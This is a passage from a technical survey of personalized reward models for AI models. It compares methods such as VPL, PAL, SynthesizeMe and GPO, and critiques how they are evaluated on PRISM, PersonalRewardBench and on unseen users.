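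The shared features are harder to fit because the network and all the training users' weights must be learned together, and the network's outputs are multiplied by those weights. The loss then has many local minima, and training can get stuck in a bad one. PReF therefore starts from a rough solution. It arranges the recorded choices in a table of users and pairs, uses singular value decomposition to find the few patterns that explain most of the table, and then refines them by fitting the choices directly. LoRe divides each user's total loss by their number of choices, so that people who answered hundreds of questions don't dominate the training.

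Many different sets of features and weights also give the same scores and therefore predict exactly the same choices. For example, doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves all scores the same, and so does replacing "brevity" and "warmth" with their sum and difference and adjusting the weights to match. This calls for caution about Barreto and colleagues' suggestion that each feature can be read as a criterion by which people judge answers.

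LoRe limits this freedom by requiring each user's weights to be zero or more and to add up to one. This keeps the weights from growing indefinitely, but it also rules out negative weights such as the −0.34 in the table. A LoRe model can therefore represent someone who dislikes warmth only if training has produced another feature that rewards coolness.

A shared model can't supply the features needed to fit one person, because opposed tastes for something like warmth cancel out in pooled choices, so training does little to make the model represent warmth. Barreto and colleagues refitted only the last layer of a shared model to each user, and this did about as well as no adaptation.

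Even with well-trained features, the method can't learn a preference that no combination of those features captures, such as a preference for letters that sound like the user's late father, however many choices the user makes. Using more features reduces this risk, but each one adds a weight to estimate from the same few choices. Barreto and colleagues warn that with too many features, the model in effect becomes a separate reward model for each person.

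The simple form also lets a developer produce answers for a new user without training a new assistant. The developer trains one assistant for each feature, then blends them according to the user's weights. Best-of-n selection also works: the developer generates several answers and picks the one with the highest r_h.

### Hidden variables and prototypes

The weighted-sum methods solve a small fitting problem for each new user. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, had already proposed training a network to do this step. Their method, VPL, treats a user's tastes as a hidden variable z, a list of numbers that nobody observes directly. One network, the encoder, takes the user's context set C and produces a bell-shaped probability distribution q(z | C) over possible values of z. A second network takes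 a prompt, an answer and a value of z, and produces a score. Training maximizes

E[ln P(y chosen over y′ | x, z)] − D(q(z | C) ‖ p(z))

where the average E is over values of z drawn from q. The first part rewards accurate predictions. In the second part, D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the user's distribution is from a fixed starting distribution p(z) that is the same for everyone. Because z is drawn at random, nearby values have to give similar scores, which should help when a new user lands between the training users. For an unseen user, the encoder reads the context set once and no further training takes place.

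The second part can also prevent the model from personalizing. If a user has made only a few choices, knowing z may improve the predictions by less than the divergence penalty. The encoder then scores best by giving everyone the starting distribution, which turns the personal model into a shared one. Researchers call this posterior collapse.

Poddar and colleagues also had trouble with the scale of the scores. The gap between two answers' scores depends on how consistent a person is, so someone who picks the brisk letter every time gets a much larger gap than someone who picks it 73% of the time. An assistant trained on both users' scores would learn mostly from the first user, even if the second user cares just as much. VPL therefore keeps the scores within a fixed range by deriving them from a classifier that compares pairs.

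Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, took the idea of an ideal point from psychology. Each answer is a point in a space, each user has an ideal point a_u in the same space, and the user tends to choose whichever answer is closer to it:

P(y chosen over y′) = h(‖f(x, y′) − f(a_u)‖² − ‖f(x, y) − f(a_u)‖²)

The network f learns a space in which distance matches people's judgements, and h can be any increasing function that equals one half at zero. An ideal point lets the model represent a user who prefers a certain amount of something to either more or less of it. For example, if a user's ideal letter has 150 words, a letter of 120 words beats both one of 300 and one of 40.

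PAL is closer to the weighted-sum methods than it looks. Write c for f(a_u) and multiply out the squares. The term ‖c‖² appears in both distances and cancels, leaving

‖f(x, y′)‖² − ‖f(x, y)‖² + 2⟨f(x, y) − f(x, y′), c⟩

Only the last term depends on the user, and it is a sum of feature differences weighted by c. Bose and colleagues note that a second version of PAL, in which the ideal point depends on the prompt, is a special case of their formula.

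PAL makes each user's ideal point a mix of K shared prototypes, with weights that are zero or more and add up to one, to avoid estimating a whole point from a few choices. For a new user, it fits only these weights. If the user has made no choices yet, it can start from the average of the users already fitted. The mix can't fall outside the range the prototypes cover. For example, if the prototypes represent preferences for letters of 100 and 300 words, a user who wants 50 words is placed at 100.

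A more recent method, VRF, combines VPL's encoder with shared features and keeps track of uncertainty in each user's weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* criticises the weighted-sum methods for fitting each user in isolation and for giving weights based on three choices the same certainty as weights based on three hundred.

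VRF turns each choice in the context set into an estimate of the user's position, with a variance that measures how uncertain the estimate is. It then averages the estimates, giving more weight to those with lower variance. If one choice suggests position 1 with variance 0.25 and another suggests position 0 with variance 1, the combined position is 0.8 and the variance is 0.2. Each shared feature also has a position and variance, and VRF gives more weight to features closer to the user. It computes a new user's weights in one pass through the encoder.

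Finally, VRF makes its prediction less confident when the user's features disagree about a pair. Let μ be the weighted average of the features' score differences and s² their weighted variance. The predicted probability is

σ(μ / √(1 + πs²/8))

where π is the number 3.14. Take two letters again. If a user's whole weight is on one feature that scores the brisk letter 1 higher, μ is 1, s² is 0 and the prediction is 73%. If another user's weight is split evenly between a feature that scores it 3 higher and one that scores it 1 lower, μ is still 1 but s² is 4, and the prediction drops to 65%. The adjustment never changes which letter the model favors. It can affect pairwise accuracy only through training, where it reduces the influence of uncertain estimates.

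The variance of a user's position always shrinks as choices come in, even if they conflict, although the paper argues that someone whose choices spread across several styles should have a more uncertain profile than someone consistent. Two choices that suggest positions 3 and −3, each with variance 1, give position 0 with variance 0.5, the same variance that two agreeing choices would give. Conflict has an effect only later, if the middle position is about equally far from several features and the weights spread out.

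### Training a model to adapt

VPL's encoder learns to adapt from examples of other users. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, used the same principle earlier, without a hidden variable. They added a separate small network, GPO, to a language model and trained it as follows:

1. Pick a group of people at random from the training groups.
2. Split its recorded preferences at random into a context set and a target set, varying the size of the context set.
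3. Give the network the context set and the target questions, and adjust it to predict the target preferences better.

Over many rounds, the network learns how to use a context set, whoever it comes from. This is called meta-learning. For a new group, the developer supplies a context set without changing any parameters.

Long answers would soon make the context set too large for the network, so GPO replaces each prompt and answer with the average of the vectors that the language model computes for their tokens. Averaging loses detail, and two answers that differ in one important sentence can end up with nearly the same average. The network has no information about the order of the examples, so shuffling the context set doesn't change its predictions.

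Zhao and colleagues built GPO on opinion surveys covering 22 American demographic groups and 14 countries. The preferences were mostly the shares of a group that picked each answer option. They also adapted GPO to individual survey respondents. Later researchers applied it to pairs of chatbot answers, which are longer than survey options and leave more room for the attribution problem.

*FSPO* (2025) puts the user's labelled pairs in the language model's prompt and trains the model to use them. Most of the training users are simulated, because few datasets have many choices from many real people. In the test on real people, participants first labelled pairs in an app, and those pairs went into the prompt. The training seems to matter, because two leading chatbots of 2024 that received ten labelled pairs without such training did no better than guessing for Barreto and colleagues' simulated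 users.

Both methods can learn only the kinds of variation found among their training users. If the simulated users differ in expertise and tone but real users also differ in how much they trust official sources, the model will not have learned to detect differences in trust. A prompt can also hold only a limited number of pairs.

### Describing the user in words

Text is the easiest kind of user information to add, because it works with any language model, including one whose parameters the developer can't change. The user can also read and correct the text.

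Kirk and colleagues tested two ways of personalizing an assistant. One put demographic details such as age, gender and employment status into the assistant's instructions. The other added a short profile that GPT-4o wrote from the participant's demographics, stated preferences, past conversations and choices. With demographics alone, two people with the same details get the same assistant even if their tastes differ. A written profile can distinguish between them, but this procedure doesn't check whether the profile predicts what the person would choose.

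Other methods retrieve or store pieces of the user's history. Dong and colleagues search a user's past choices for the three prompts most similar to the new one and show them to a language model with the chosen and rejected answers. This works best when the user has asked about similar topics before, and the model must infer the user's reasons for each choice. Ryan and colleagues imitate ChatGPT's memory feature by having a language model write one to five insights about the user after each interaction and supplying all of them later. These notes may include many facts about the user, such as a job, a dog or a trip to Lisbon, that don't affect which answer they prefer.

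**Personas checked on held-back choices.** SynthesizeMe, the method of Ryan and colleagues, tackles attribution by proposing reasons and testing them. It sets aside part of the user's context set as a check and goes through three steps:

1. A language model looks at a pair from the rest of the context set without seeing the choice, guesses which answer the user preferred and explains why. The method discards explanations that came with a wrong guess. It repeats this for ten random selections of pairs and keeps the set of explanations that leads to the best predictions on the held-back choices.
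2. A language model turns the surviving explanations into a short persona.
3. With the persona in the prompt, the method makes ten more attempts to find a set of example choices, and again keeps the set that does best on the held-back choices.

The result is a prompt with a persona and examples. Fitting a new user repeats the same steps and changes no parameters. Ryan and colleagues optimized the instructions for writing personas once, on PRISM, and reused them for Chatbot Arena users.

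The strength of the check depends on the held-back choices. In the cover-letter example, "likes brevity" and "dislikes warmth" both predict the first choice correctly, and a held-back pair separates them only if the shorter letter is also the warmer one. A bigger worry is that a persona can pass the check by chance without describing the user. If a user has made ten choices, the method holds back four, and ten sets of explanations all predict at random, the probability that at least one set gets all four right is 1 − (15/16)¹⁰, or 48%.

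**Learned summaries.** In *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) train a language model to summarize a user's history, which can include conversations without any recorded choices. A reward model uses the summary to predict the user's choices. The summary writer is rewarded when those predictions are good, and the reward model trains on the summaries, as the project's page, *Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS)*, explains. For an unseen user, the trained writer summarizes whatever history exists, and a developer can give that summary to a different assistant. An earlier method, *RLPF*, also trained a language model to write summaries that help predict what a user will do, though it didn't address choices between chatbot answers.

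*High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several rewards for training models that summarize different kinds of user data. When the reward was the probability that a predictor gave to the correct outcome, the summaries concentrated on the user's activities and left out most of the other material. A few decisive facts raised the probability a lot, while subtler ones hardly changed it. The reward still rose during training, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the omissions. In a preference model, the subtler facts might be the ones that matter for an unusual prompt.

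**Generated scoring criteria.** *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write new scoring criteria for every prompt. The model receives a sample of the user's past choices and any preferences they have stated. It writes a persona for the situation and a list of weighted criteria, then scores each answer against them. The criteria can therefore reflect that someone wants short answers while driving and expressive ones at home, which a fixed persona or summary can't easily express.

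Zhang and colleagues train this model in three stages. It first imitates examples of such evaluations, filtered for quality. It then trains by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on whether it gave the chosen answer the higher score and how well its written criteria cover the user's stated preferences, as judged by another language model. Rewarding this coverage discourages evaluations that reach the right score for an irrelevant reason. The last stage uses harder pairs and bases the reward only on the scores.

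People with little history borrow from others. The method groups users into prototypes by the similarity of their inferred preferences, places the new user in the nearest group and finds the n most similar users in it. The final score of an answer is

s = (average over m evaluations for the user) + (average over n evaluations for similar users)

Repeating the evaluation for the same user averages out random variation in how the model words its criteria. Including similar users helps when the user has little history of their own. But the user's average and the similar users' average count equally, however much history the user has. If a user's own evaluations give the brisk letter 7 and the warm letter 6, while those of similar users give them 5 and 8, the totals are 12 and 14 and the warm letter is chosen. That could be a sensible correction for someone with three recorded choices, but for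 someone with three hundred it would override a well-supported preference.

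## How is fit scored on choices already recorded?

A user embedding, a set of feature weights and a written persona can all be used to predict which of two answers a user will choose. Researchers can therefore compare such different methods using only choices that people have already made.

### The standard procedure

Researchers split each user's choices into a context set and a target set, adapt the model with the first, score its predictions on the second and average the results over all users. The split can go wrong if choices from one conversation end up in both sets, because the model then learns from much of the text it is tested on. To reduce this risk, Ryan and colleagues order each user's conversations by time. The first 50% of the choices and the next 20% form the context set, and the last 30% form the target set. The middle 20% is reserved for checking candidate personas and examples.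 Ordering by time also resembles real use, where a model learns from past choices and predicts later ones.

The averaging step can change which model looks better. Suppose Ana has 80 target choices and Ben has 20.

| | Ana | Ben | Average by choice | Average by user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 64 right (80%) | 8 right (40%) | 72% | 60% |
| Model B | 56 right (70%) | 14 right (70%) | 70% | 70% |

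Model A scores higher when accuracy is averaged over choices, because Ana supplied four fifths of the data, but Model B scores ten points higher when it is averaged over users. The average over choices estimates how often a model will be right across all the choices it handles, provided that heavy users stay heavy users. The average over users estimates how well a model does for a person picked at random, which is closer to individual fit. It is usually noisier, because someone with three target choices can only score 0, 33, 67 or 100% and counts as much as someone with 300.

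### Records that show who chose

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and paid them to talk to 21 language models. Each participant filled in a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from an AI system. They then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial in their community.

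Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show the number. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two answers at each turn. This produced 68,371 rated answers, each linked to the rater's profile.

Researchers turn these ratings into two-way choices by pairing up the answers to each message. Four answers rated 80, 72, 40 and 15 make six pairs. Ryan and colleagues drop pairs whose ratings differ by less than 10%, which leaves five here. Those five pairs come from one reading of four answers, so they carry less information than five separate choices would. Pairs from later turns are harder to predict, since both answers come from the same model and tend to be more alike.

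PRISM covers only English speakers, and the models had instructions to answer in 50 words or fewer. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely judged the same answers.

Community Alignment, the dataset from which Eldagla and colleagues drew their 200 users, fills some of these gaps. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares it with PRISM. In this table, a comparison is the choice of one answer from all the answers to a message.

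| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Prompts judged by at least ten people | none | 2,582 |

Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in their own words, which should help in working out why someone preferred an answer.

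The larger difference is in how the answers were written. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. One person wants comfort that draws on their faith, and another wants secular advice. If every answer on offer is secular, their choices can't reveal this difference. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that preferences ranged widely between traditional and secular values. Yet when a language model wrote four answers independently, only about 15% of the sets contained at least one that leaned traditional. When they asked a model to write all four together and represent diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. They used the second method to build Community Alignment.

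They also tested whether assistants could learn such preferences from PRISM's prompts. A judge model labelled the answers, always favouring one value, such as tradition. Assistants fine-tuned on PRISM's original answers showed little sign of learning the preference, beating their untrained versions only about half the time. Those fine-tuned on the more varied answers won about 70–90% of comparisons. The judge's labels were far more consistent than a person's choices, so the original answers must have been the obstacle. Scoring on recorded choices doesn't reveal this problem, because a model that ignores a user's faith loses no accuracy if no target pair includes a religious answer.

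### PersonalRewardBench

Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench from PRISM and 33,000 votes by 13,383 Chatbot Arena users. They applied three filters. The first keeps users with at least five pairs. The second uses GPT-4o-mini to classify whether reasonable people could disagree about the answers, and removes requests where they could not, such as sorting a list of numbers. GPT-4o-mini was right on 83% of the examples that the researchers labelled by hand. The third removes pairs on which five language models all agree when predicting the user's choice, with each pair shown in both orders.

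| Pairs (users) left after each filter | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least five pairs per user | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Reasonable people could disagree | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Automatic judges disagree | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (723) |

About half of the remaining users, 89 from Chatbot Arena and 378 from PRISM, serve as test users. The others are for training and tuning.

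The third filter lowers scores by design. It removes the pairs on which the judges are unanimous, and with them most of what people agree on, which is what a shared model predicts best. For example, the judges might be unanimous on 600 of 1,000 pairs and divided on 400. If the unanimous verdict matches the user's choice 80% of the time, and a typical judge matches it 55% of the time on the divided pairs, that judge scores 70% before the filter and 55% after it. A score in the fifties on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would be right on ordinary pairs.

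The filter may also keep disagreements that aren't purely personal. Judges can split over two answers that are about equally good, and users would probably change their own choices on such pairs if asked again, as people did in the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Nobody retested the PersonalRewardBench users, so the best achievable score is unknown.

These results are for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with 95% intervals. A "judge" is a language model that receives the two answers and predicts the user's choice without any fine-tuning.

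| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge, no information about the user | 53.7 ± 4.1% | 52.8 ± 1.2% |
| Judge with SynthesizeMe persona and examples | 61.6 ± 4.0% | 55.2 ± 1.3% |
| GPO | 56.7 ± 4.1% | 56.5 ± 1.2% |
| VPL | 54.9 ± 5.7% | 58.2 ± 1.8% |
| PAL | 56.7 ± 5.8% | 54.2 ± 1.7% |
| Shared Bradley-Terry model | 68.3 ± 5.5% | 64.3 ± 1.7% |
| Same model with SynthesizeMe persona and examples | 69.7 ± 5.3% | 62.7 ± 1.7% |

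The Chatbot Arena results rest on little data. Every published percentage corresponds to a whole number of correct predictions out of 284 pairs, or out of 568 where a method judged each pair in both orders. There are about three pairs per test user, and accuracy is averaged over choices, not users. PAL's score falls from 60.6% with a smaller Llama model to 56.7% with this one, a difference of 11 pairs. The interval widths match those calculated by treating every prediction as independent. But predictions for the same user, or for the same pair in two orders, are not independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

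The shared Bradley-Terry model beats every earlier personal method on both datasets, even on pairs selected to suit personalisation. But it also had far more training data, because it didn't need context sets and Ryan and colleagues could train it on all the unfiltered data except the test users' target choices. GPO, VPL and PAL need users with a context set, which left only 23 people to train on in Chatbot Arena. The gap therefore shows how much ordinary training data helps, but it isn't evidence that personal information is useless.

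The last two rows of the table are a fairer test because both models learned from the same choices. Adding personas and examples raised accuracy by 1.4 points on Chatbot Arena and lowered it by 1.6 on PRISM. Across both datasets and three model sizes, at least one version of SynthesizeMe slightly improved the fine-tuned model in three of six cases, but every gain was within the intervals. The gains were clearer for unadapted judges. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the best version raised accuracy on PRISM from 54.4% to 57.8%.

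Even this comparison is complicated, because the same 70-billion-parameter model was one of the five judges in the filter. The filter removed every pair that all five predicted correctly, which lowers the model's score without personal information. Older public records have a different problem, because models may have been trained on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.1% on the Chatbot Arena pairs with no information about the user, and Ryan and colleagues suspect that its training included the published votes.

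Zhang and colleagues report that P-GenRM improves on earlier methods by an average of 2.31% on benchmarks of personal reward models, and by about 3% more when evaluations are repeated and similar users are included. Gains of this size would be hard to detect on 284 pairs, but the PRISM half is large enough to detect them.

### Pairs written to order

Ma and colleagues generated new pairs instead of filtering old ones. Their benchmark, published in April 2026, has the confusingly similar name Personalized RewardBench. It starts from questions people had posted, along with each person's earlier posts and a rubric listing the points they want an answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question. Its instructions for the "chosen" answer listed the rubric's points as things the user expected, while those for the "rejected" answer listed the same points as things to avoid. This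 produced 2,830 pairs, one per user, in three domains.

The best result was 75.94%, from Gemini 3 Flash in the lifestyle domain. Ma and colleagues conclude that the leading models of the time struggled with personalisation. They argue that the two answers in each pair are similar in general quality and differ only in how well they suit the user.

One reason to doubt that the benchmark measures personal fit is that no user ever chose between the answers. Five annotators rated them from 1 to 5, judging personal fit by how well an answer covered the written rubric. Their ratings confirm that Gemini followed its instructions (in the society domain, chosen answers averaged 4.93 on the rubric and rejected ones 1.49), but not that the person who asked the question would have made the same choice.

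In the main results, most of the models also saw only the question and the answers, so a score of 76% can't come from knowing the user. If the answers differed only in personal appeal, and tastes varied freely from person to person, these models should have scored about 50%.

The annotators' ratings suggest that the models may have done better by picking the more helpful answer, which requires no knowledge of the user. Rejected answers averaged 0.27 to 0.67 points lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness across all domains. The largest gap was for helpfulness in the society domain, where chosen answers averaged 4.97 and rejected ones 4.30. If half of the rejected answers there were visibly less helpful than their partners, a judge who picked the more helpful answer in those pairs and guessed on the rest would score 75%.

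One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. A doctoral student who is bored with their research asks whether to tell their supervisor. The chosen answer recommends an open conversation with the supervisor and suggests what to propose. The rejected answer gives advice about changing the research topic and never mentions the supervisor. Almost anyone who asked that question would prefer the chosen answer because it addresses the question.

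Ma and colleagues partly accept this criticism. They say that some points in the rubrics overlap with generally good advice, which is why models score above 50% without the user's profile, but they argue that the overlap is limited. When they gave Gemini 3 Flash the rubric, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%, and they attribute the remaining gap of more than 20 points to preferences specific to the user.

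That argument is weaker than it seems because the rubric is the instruction that produced the pair, so a model that has it only needs to check which answer followed it. A high score shows that the labels are consistent, but not that anyone could infer the rubric from the user's earlier posts, as a personal model would have to. A better shared model might also close some of the gap.

They also tested whether models could be exploiting differences in style:

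- Simple classifiers that saw only features such as sentence length and the frequency of common words reached at most 65%.
- After another model had paraphrased every answer, the accuracy of six reward models changed by no more than 2.1 points.

These tests make it unlikely that style explains most of the result, although 65% is well above guessing. They don't control for differences in quality, because paraphrasing an unhelpful answer doesn't make it helpful.

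The more direct test of personal fit is whether a model improves when given the user's profile. Pasting the earlier posts into the prompt made the off-the-shelf models worse on average. Having a separate model first guess the rubric from the posts recovered the loss and often gave a small gain.

Ma and colleagues also trained five methods with and without a summary of the user. With the eight-billion-parameter Llama, the summary raised accuracy in 12 of 15 combinations of method and domain. With the three-billion-parameter version, which was often more accurate without the summary, it lowered accuracy in 10 of 15. These results are limited evidence of how well GPO, VPL or PAL work in general, because the researchers had only one question per user and had to replace the usual context set with text about the person.

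### Does a higher score lead to better answers?

Ma and colleagues also checked whether scores on their benchmark predict how useful a reward model is in practice. They used each of six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a small assistant and, separately, to train that assistant by reinforcement learning. Another language model graded the answers against the users' rubrics. The reward models' ranking by benchmark accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with their ranking by best-of-16 results and 0.37 with their ranking after reinforcement learning. For the two halves of PersonalRewardBench, the corresponding correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

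The paper calls this correlation strong, but six models are too few to support that. Two unrelated rankings of six items have a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. The benchmark did put the right model first, but the model it ranked last, with accuracy barely above guessing, came second in both practical tests. Ma and colleagues point out that they measured each model's accuracy on around 1,000 pairs per domain, to within about three points. This makes the accuracies reliable, but the correlation is still based on only six models.

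### Eight methods on the same users

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on users seen in training, which is easier for personal models because they don't have to adapt to anyone new. The table gives the average accuracy across users with the largest training sets, which had 35,000 to 100,000 samples.

| Method | P-SOUPS (simulated) | PersonalLLM (simulated) | TL;DR (human) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
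| Off-the-shelf reward model | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| Shared model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| User's ID in the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| Similar past choices in the prompt | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| GPO | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| VPL | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| Separate model for each user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| User embedding | 86% | 88% | 68% |

The user embedding, which follows the method of Li and colleagues, did best on all three datasets. Its lead over the shared model was 37 points on P-SOUPS, 14 on PersonalLLM and 4 on TL;DR. Dong and colleagues attribute these differences to the headroom, which is largest for the users of P-SOUPS, who are opposed and perfectly consistent, and smallest for the human annotators of TL;DR.

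Some personal methods failed even where there was a lot to learn, so headroom doesn't explain everything. On PersonalLLM, VPL's accuracy matched the shared model's to two decimal places for each of the eight users. Posterior collapse, in which the encoder gives every user the same distribution, would produce this result. Putting similar past choices in the prompt did no better than guessing on any dataset, probably because the seven-billion-parameter model was too weak to learn from them.

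The ranking of the methods also changed with the amount of training data. With 1,000 training samples on P-SOUPS, separate models reached 74% and the user embedding 55%. With 10,000, the embedding reached 83% and separate models 79%. On TL;DR, every model trained on 1,000 samples did worse than the off-the-shelf reward model, which had not been trained on any of these annotators' choices.

The TL;DR scores are also low because the shared model often failed to predict the majority's choice. It scored 64%, while a model that always predicted that choice would have scored 81–87%. Even if that range is somewhat too high because the group is so small, the shared model lost far more by missing what these people had in common than the best personal model gained by treating them separately.

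## Does the model carry over to people it was not trained on?

The user embedding did best in Dong and colleagues' comparison of eight methods, but that comparison covered only users in the training data. A new user has no embedding yet. To test how well a method works for new users, researchers exclude some people from training entirely, rather than holding out only some of each person's choices.

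### Testing on new people

Researchers adapt the model to a small context set from each of these unseen users, then score it on that user's target set. They repeat this with context sets of different sizes and plot accuracy against the number of choices. If accuracy rises, the model is learning from the new user, but if it stays flat, the choices aren't helping and the model is in effect one model shared by all users.

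Some reported accuracies for unseen users involve no adaptation to those users. When Chen and colleagues tested PAL on new TL;DR annotators, they gave each one the average of the learned prototypes. PAL was about as accurate as an earlier method, although PAL had only 594,000 parameters on top of a small text encoder. But it made the same predictions for every new annotator, so the result shows only that tastes shared by the old annotators carried over to the new ones.

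Other results that appear to test a model on new people actually use people from its training data. VPL's encoder can in principle handle anyone who supplies a context set, but Barreto and colleagues point out that its developers scored it on the same four simulated raters used in training. Each rater cared about a single quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. The encoder received two to eight of a rater's choices without the rater's name, so the task was only to identify which of the four known raters had made them.

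Results on users a model was trained on can be a poor guide to results on users it wasn't trained on. These are the clearest cases from two papers that tested several methods on both groups, a paper by Bose and colleagues and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, which introduced VRF.

| Method and data | Tested by | Lead over shared model, seen users | Lead over shared model, unseen users |
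| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAL on PRISM | Bose and colleagues | +6.8 points | −2.0 points |
| VPL on PersonalLLM | Bose and colleagues | +6.1 points | −3.1 points |
| PReF on PersonalLLM | VRF paper | +4.1 points | −9.4 points |

In all three tests, the personal method beat the shared model on people it was trained on but lost to it on new people. However, a competing group ran these tests and may have tuned the personal methods less carefully than its own. In the VRF paper's test on PRISM, PAL did slightly better than the shared model on both the people it was trained on and new people.

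### More people or more choices from each?

Barreto and colleagues worked out how the amount of training data limits what a developer can infer about new people. Suppose m raters, drawn at random from the population of users, each make n choices. A model's loss on a choice is its penalty for a poor prediction, here capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The training loss is the average over the recorded choices, and the true loss is the average over all users and all the choices they might make. For any given model, with probability at least 1 − δ,

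|true loss − training loss| ≤ (1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

The within-person variance, W, measures how much the loss varies across one person's choices. The between-person variance, B, measures how much the average loss varies across people. Collecting more choices from the same raters reduces only the effect of W, because n divides W but not B, while adding raters reduces the effect of both.

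Take a budget of 10,000 choices, 95% confidence, W = 0.2 and B = 0.02.

| Raters | Choices from each | Largest likely gap between training loss and true loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 0.054 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.018 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.013 |

With 100 raters, even an unlimited number of choices from each would only lower the bound from 0.054 to 0.053, because knowing those 100 people's preferences exactly would not tell the developer how well they represent everyone else.

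The bound is lowest with one choice per rater, and Barreto and colleagues suggest sampling as many raters as the budget allows. But a developer who wants to train or check a personal model's adaptation needs at least two choices from the same person, one to adapt to and one to predict, and usually many more.

The formula also applies only to a model fixed in advance. Training picks the best-fitting model out of many, so Barreto and colleagues derive a second bound that grows with the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different candidates. Letting predictions depend on the user adds candidates. This has no benefit if everyone has the same tastes, and the developer may need more data to reach the same accuracy. When tastes differ, the best personal model has a lower loss than the best shared one, and B may also shrink because the model fits people more evenly.

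The same reasoning applies when researchers test a finished model. If a wrong prediction counts as 1 and a correct one as 0, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

√((W/n + B)/m)

where m and n now refer to the test users and their target choices. The values above, W = 0.2 and B = 0.02, describe a model that is right about 67% of the time, with a standard deviation of 14 points from person to person. Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on 20 unseen TL;DR annotators with roughly 2,000 target choices each, about 40,000 in all. With these variances, the standard error would be 3.2 points, and more choices from the same 20 people would hardly change it. Their PRISM test had 643 unseen people with about four choices each. That is only about 2,500 choices, but the standard error would be about 1 point. (A comparison of two models on the same people can be more precise, because people who are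 hard to predict lower both scores.)

### Simulated newcomers

Barreto and colleagues tested their reward-feature model on simulated users, each defined by 13 likes and dislikes. In the standard setting, a user has a 70% chance of liking each feature. The researchers trained the model on the choices of 60 such users and tested it on 500 others. The shared model predicted 62.6% of the new users' choices.

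| Choices from each new user | Accuracy of the personal model |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

With ten choices, the personal model is eight points ahead of the shared one, and with 30 it is 14 points ahead. With five or fewer it is behind, so a service that switched to the personal model after a user's first few choices would make its predictions worse. The method fits a newcomer's weights from that person's choices alone. Pulling the weights towards the training users' average should avoid the early drop in accuracy, because accuracy would then start near the shared model's. The figure for 30 choices has a 99% interval of almost eight points either way, so the table is weak evidence of how much the later choices help.

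Accuracy on new users also rose as the number of training raters grew from 20 to 100, as the theory predicts. But the researchers kept the number of choices per rater about the same, so the total amount of data also grew fivefold. The experiment doesn't show whether accuracy would rise if the same total number of choices were spread over more people.

Two versions of an earlier non-linear method, which has more parameters to fit, reached 52–55% with ten choices and 56–57% with a hundred, still below the shared model. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than guessing with ten choices in the prompt. Barreto and colleagues suspected that both models were ignoring the examples and applying their own standard for a good answer. They checked this with a simulated user who always chose the answer that GPT-4 scored as more helpful. Gemini was right 63.4% of the time without examples and 62.0%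 with ten, and GPT-4o was right 63.9% of the time with ten.

The prompt may partly explain the poor result. It instructed the models to act as an impartial judge and to "be as objective as possible", and it presented the earlier choices as help in understanding the task. It left out that the choices came from one person whose taste the model should predict. For this reason, and because both models date from 2024, the result is weak evidence that language models can't learn a person's taste from examples.

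In another experiment, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as simulated users, eight to label one dataset and ten to label PersonalLLM. They trained on all but one of these users, gave the personal model 50 choices from the one left out, and repeated this until each had been left out. The personal model matched or clearly beat the shared model in most cases. The researchers had kept only pairs on which at least three reward models disagreed with the majority, so the test covers only pairs where a personal model could improve on a shared one.

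Dong and colleagues ran a similar test on PersonalLLM with 30, 100 or 300 choices from each new user. Their user embedding could not adapt to new users, so they compared GPO with two simple alternatives. One finds the existing user with the most similar preferences and uses that user's reward model. The other trains the shared model a little further on the new user's choices. GPO clearly beat both and was nearly as accurate as a separate model trained on 100,000 choices.

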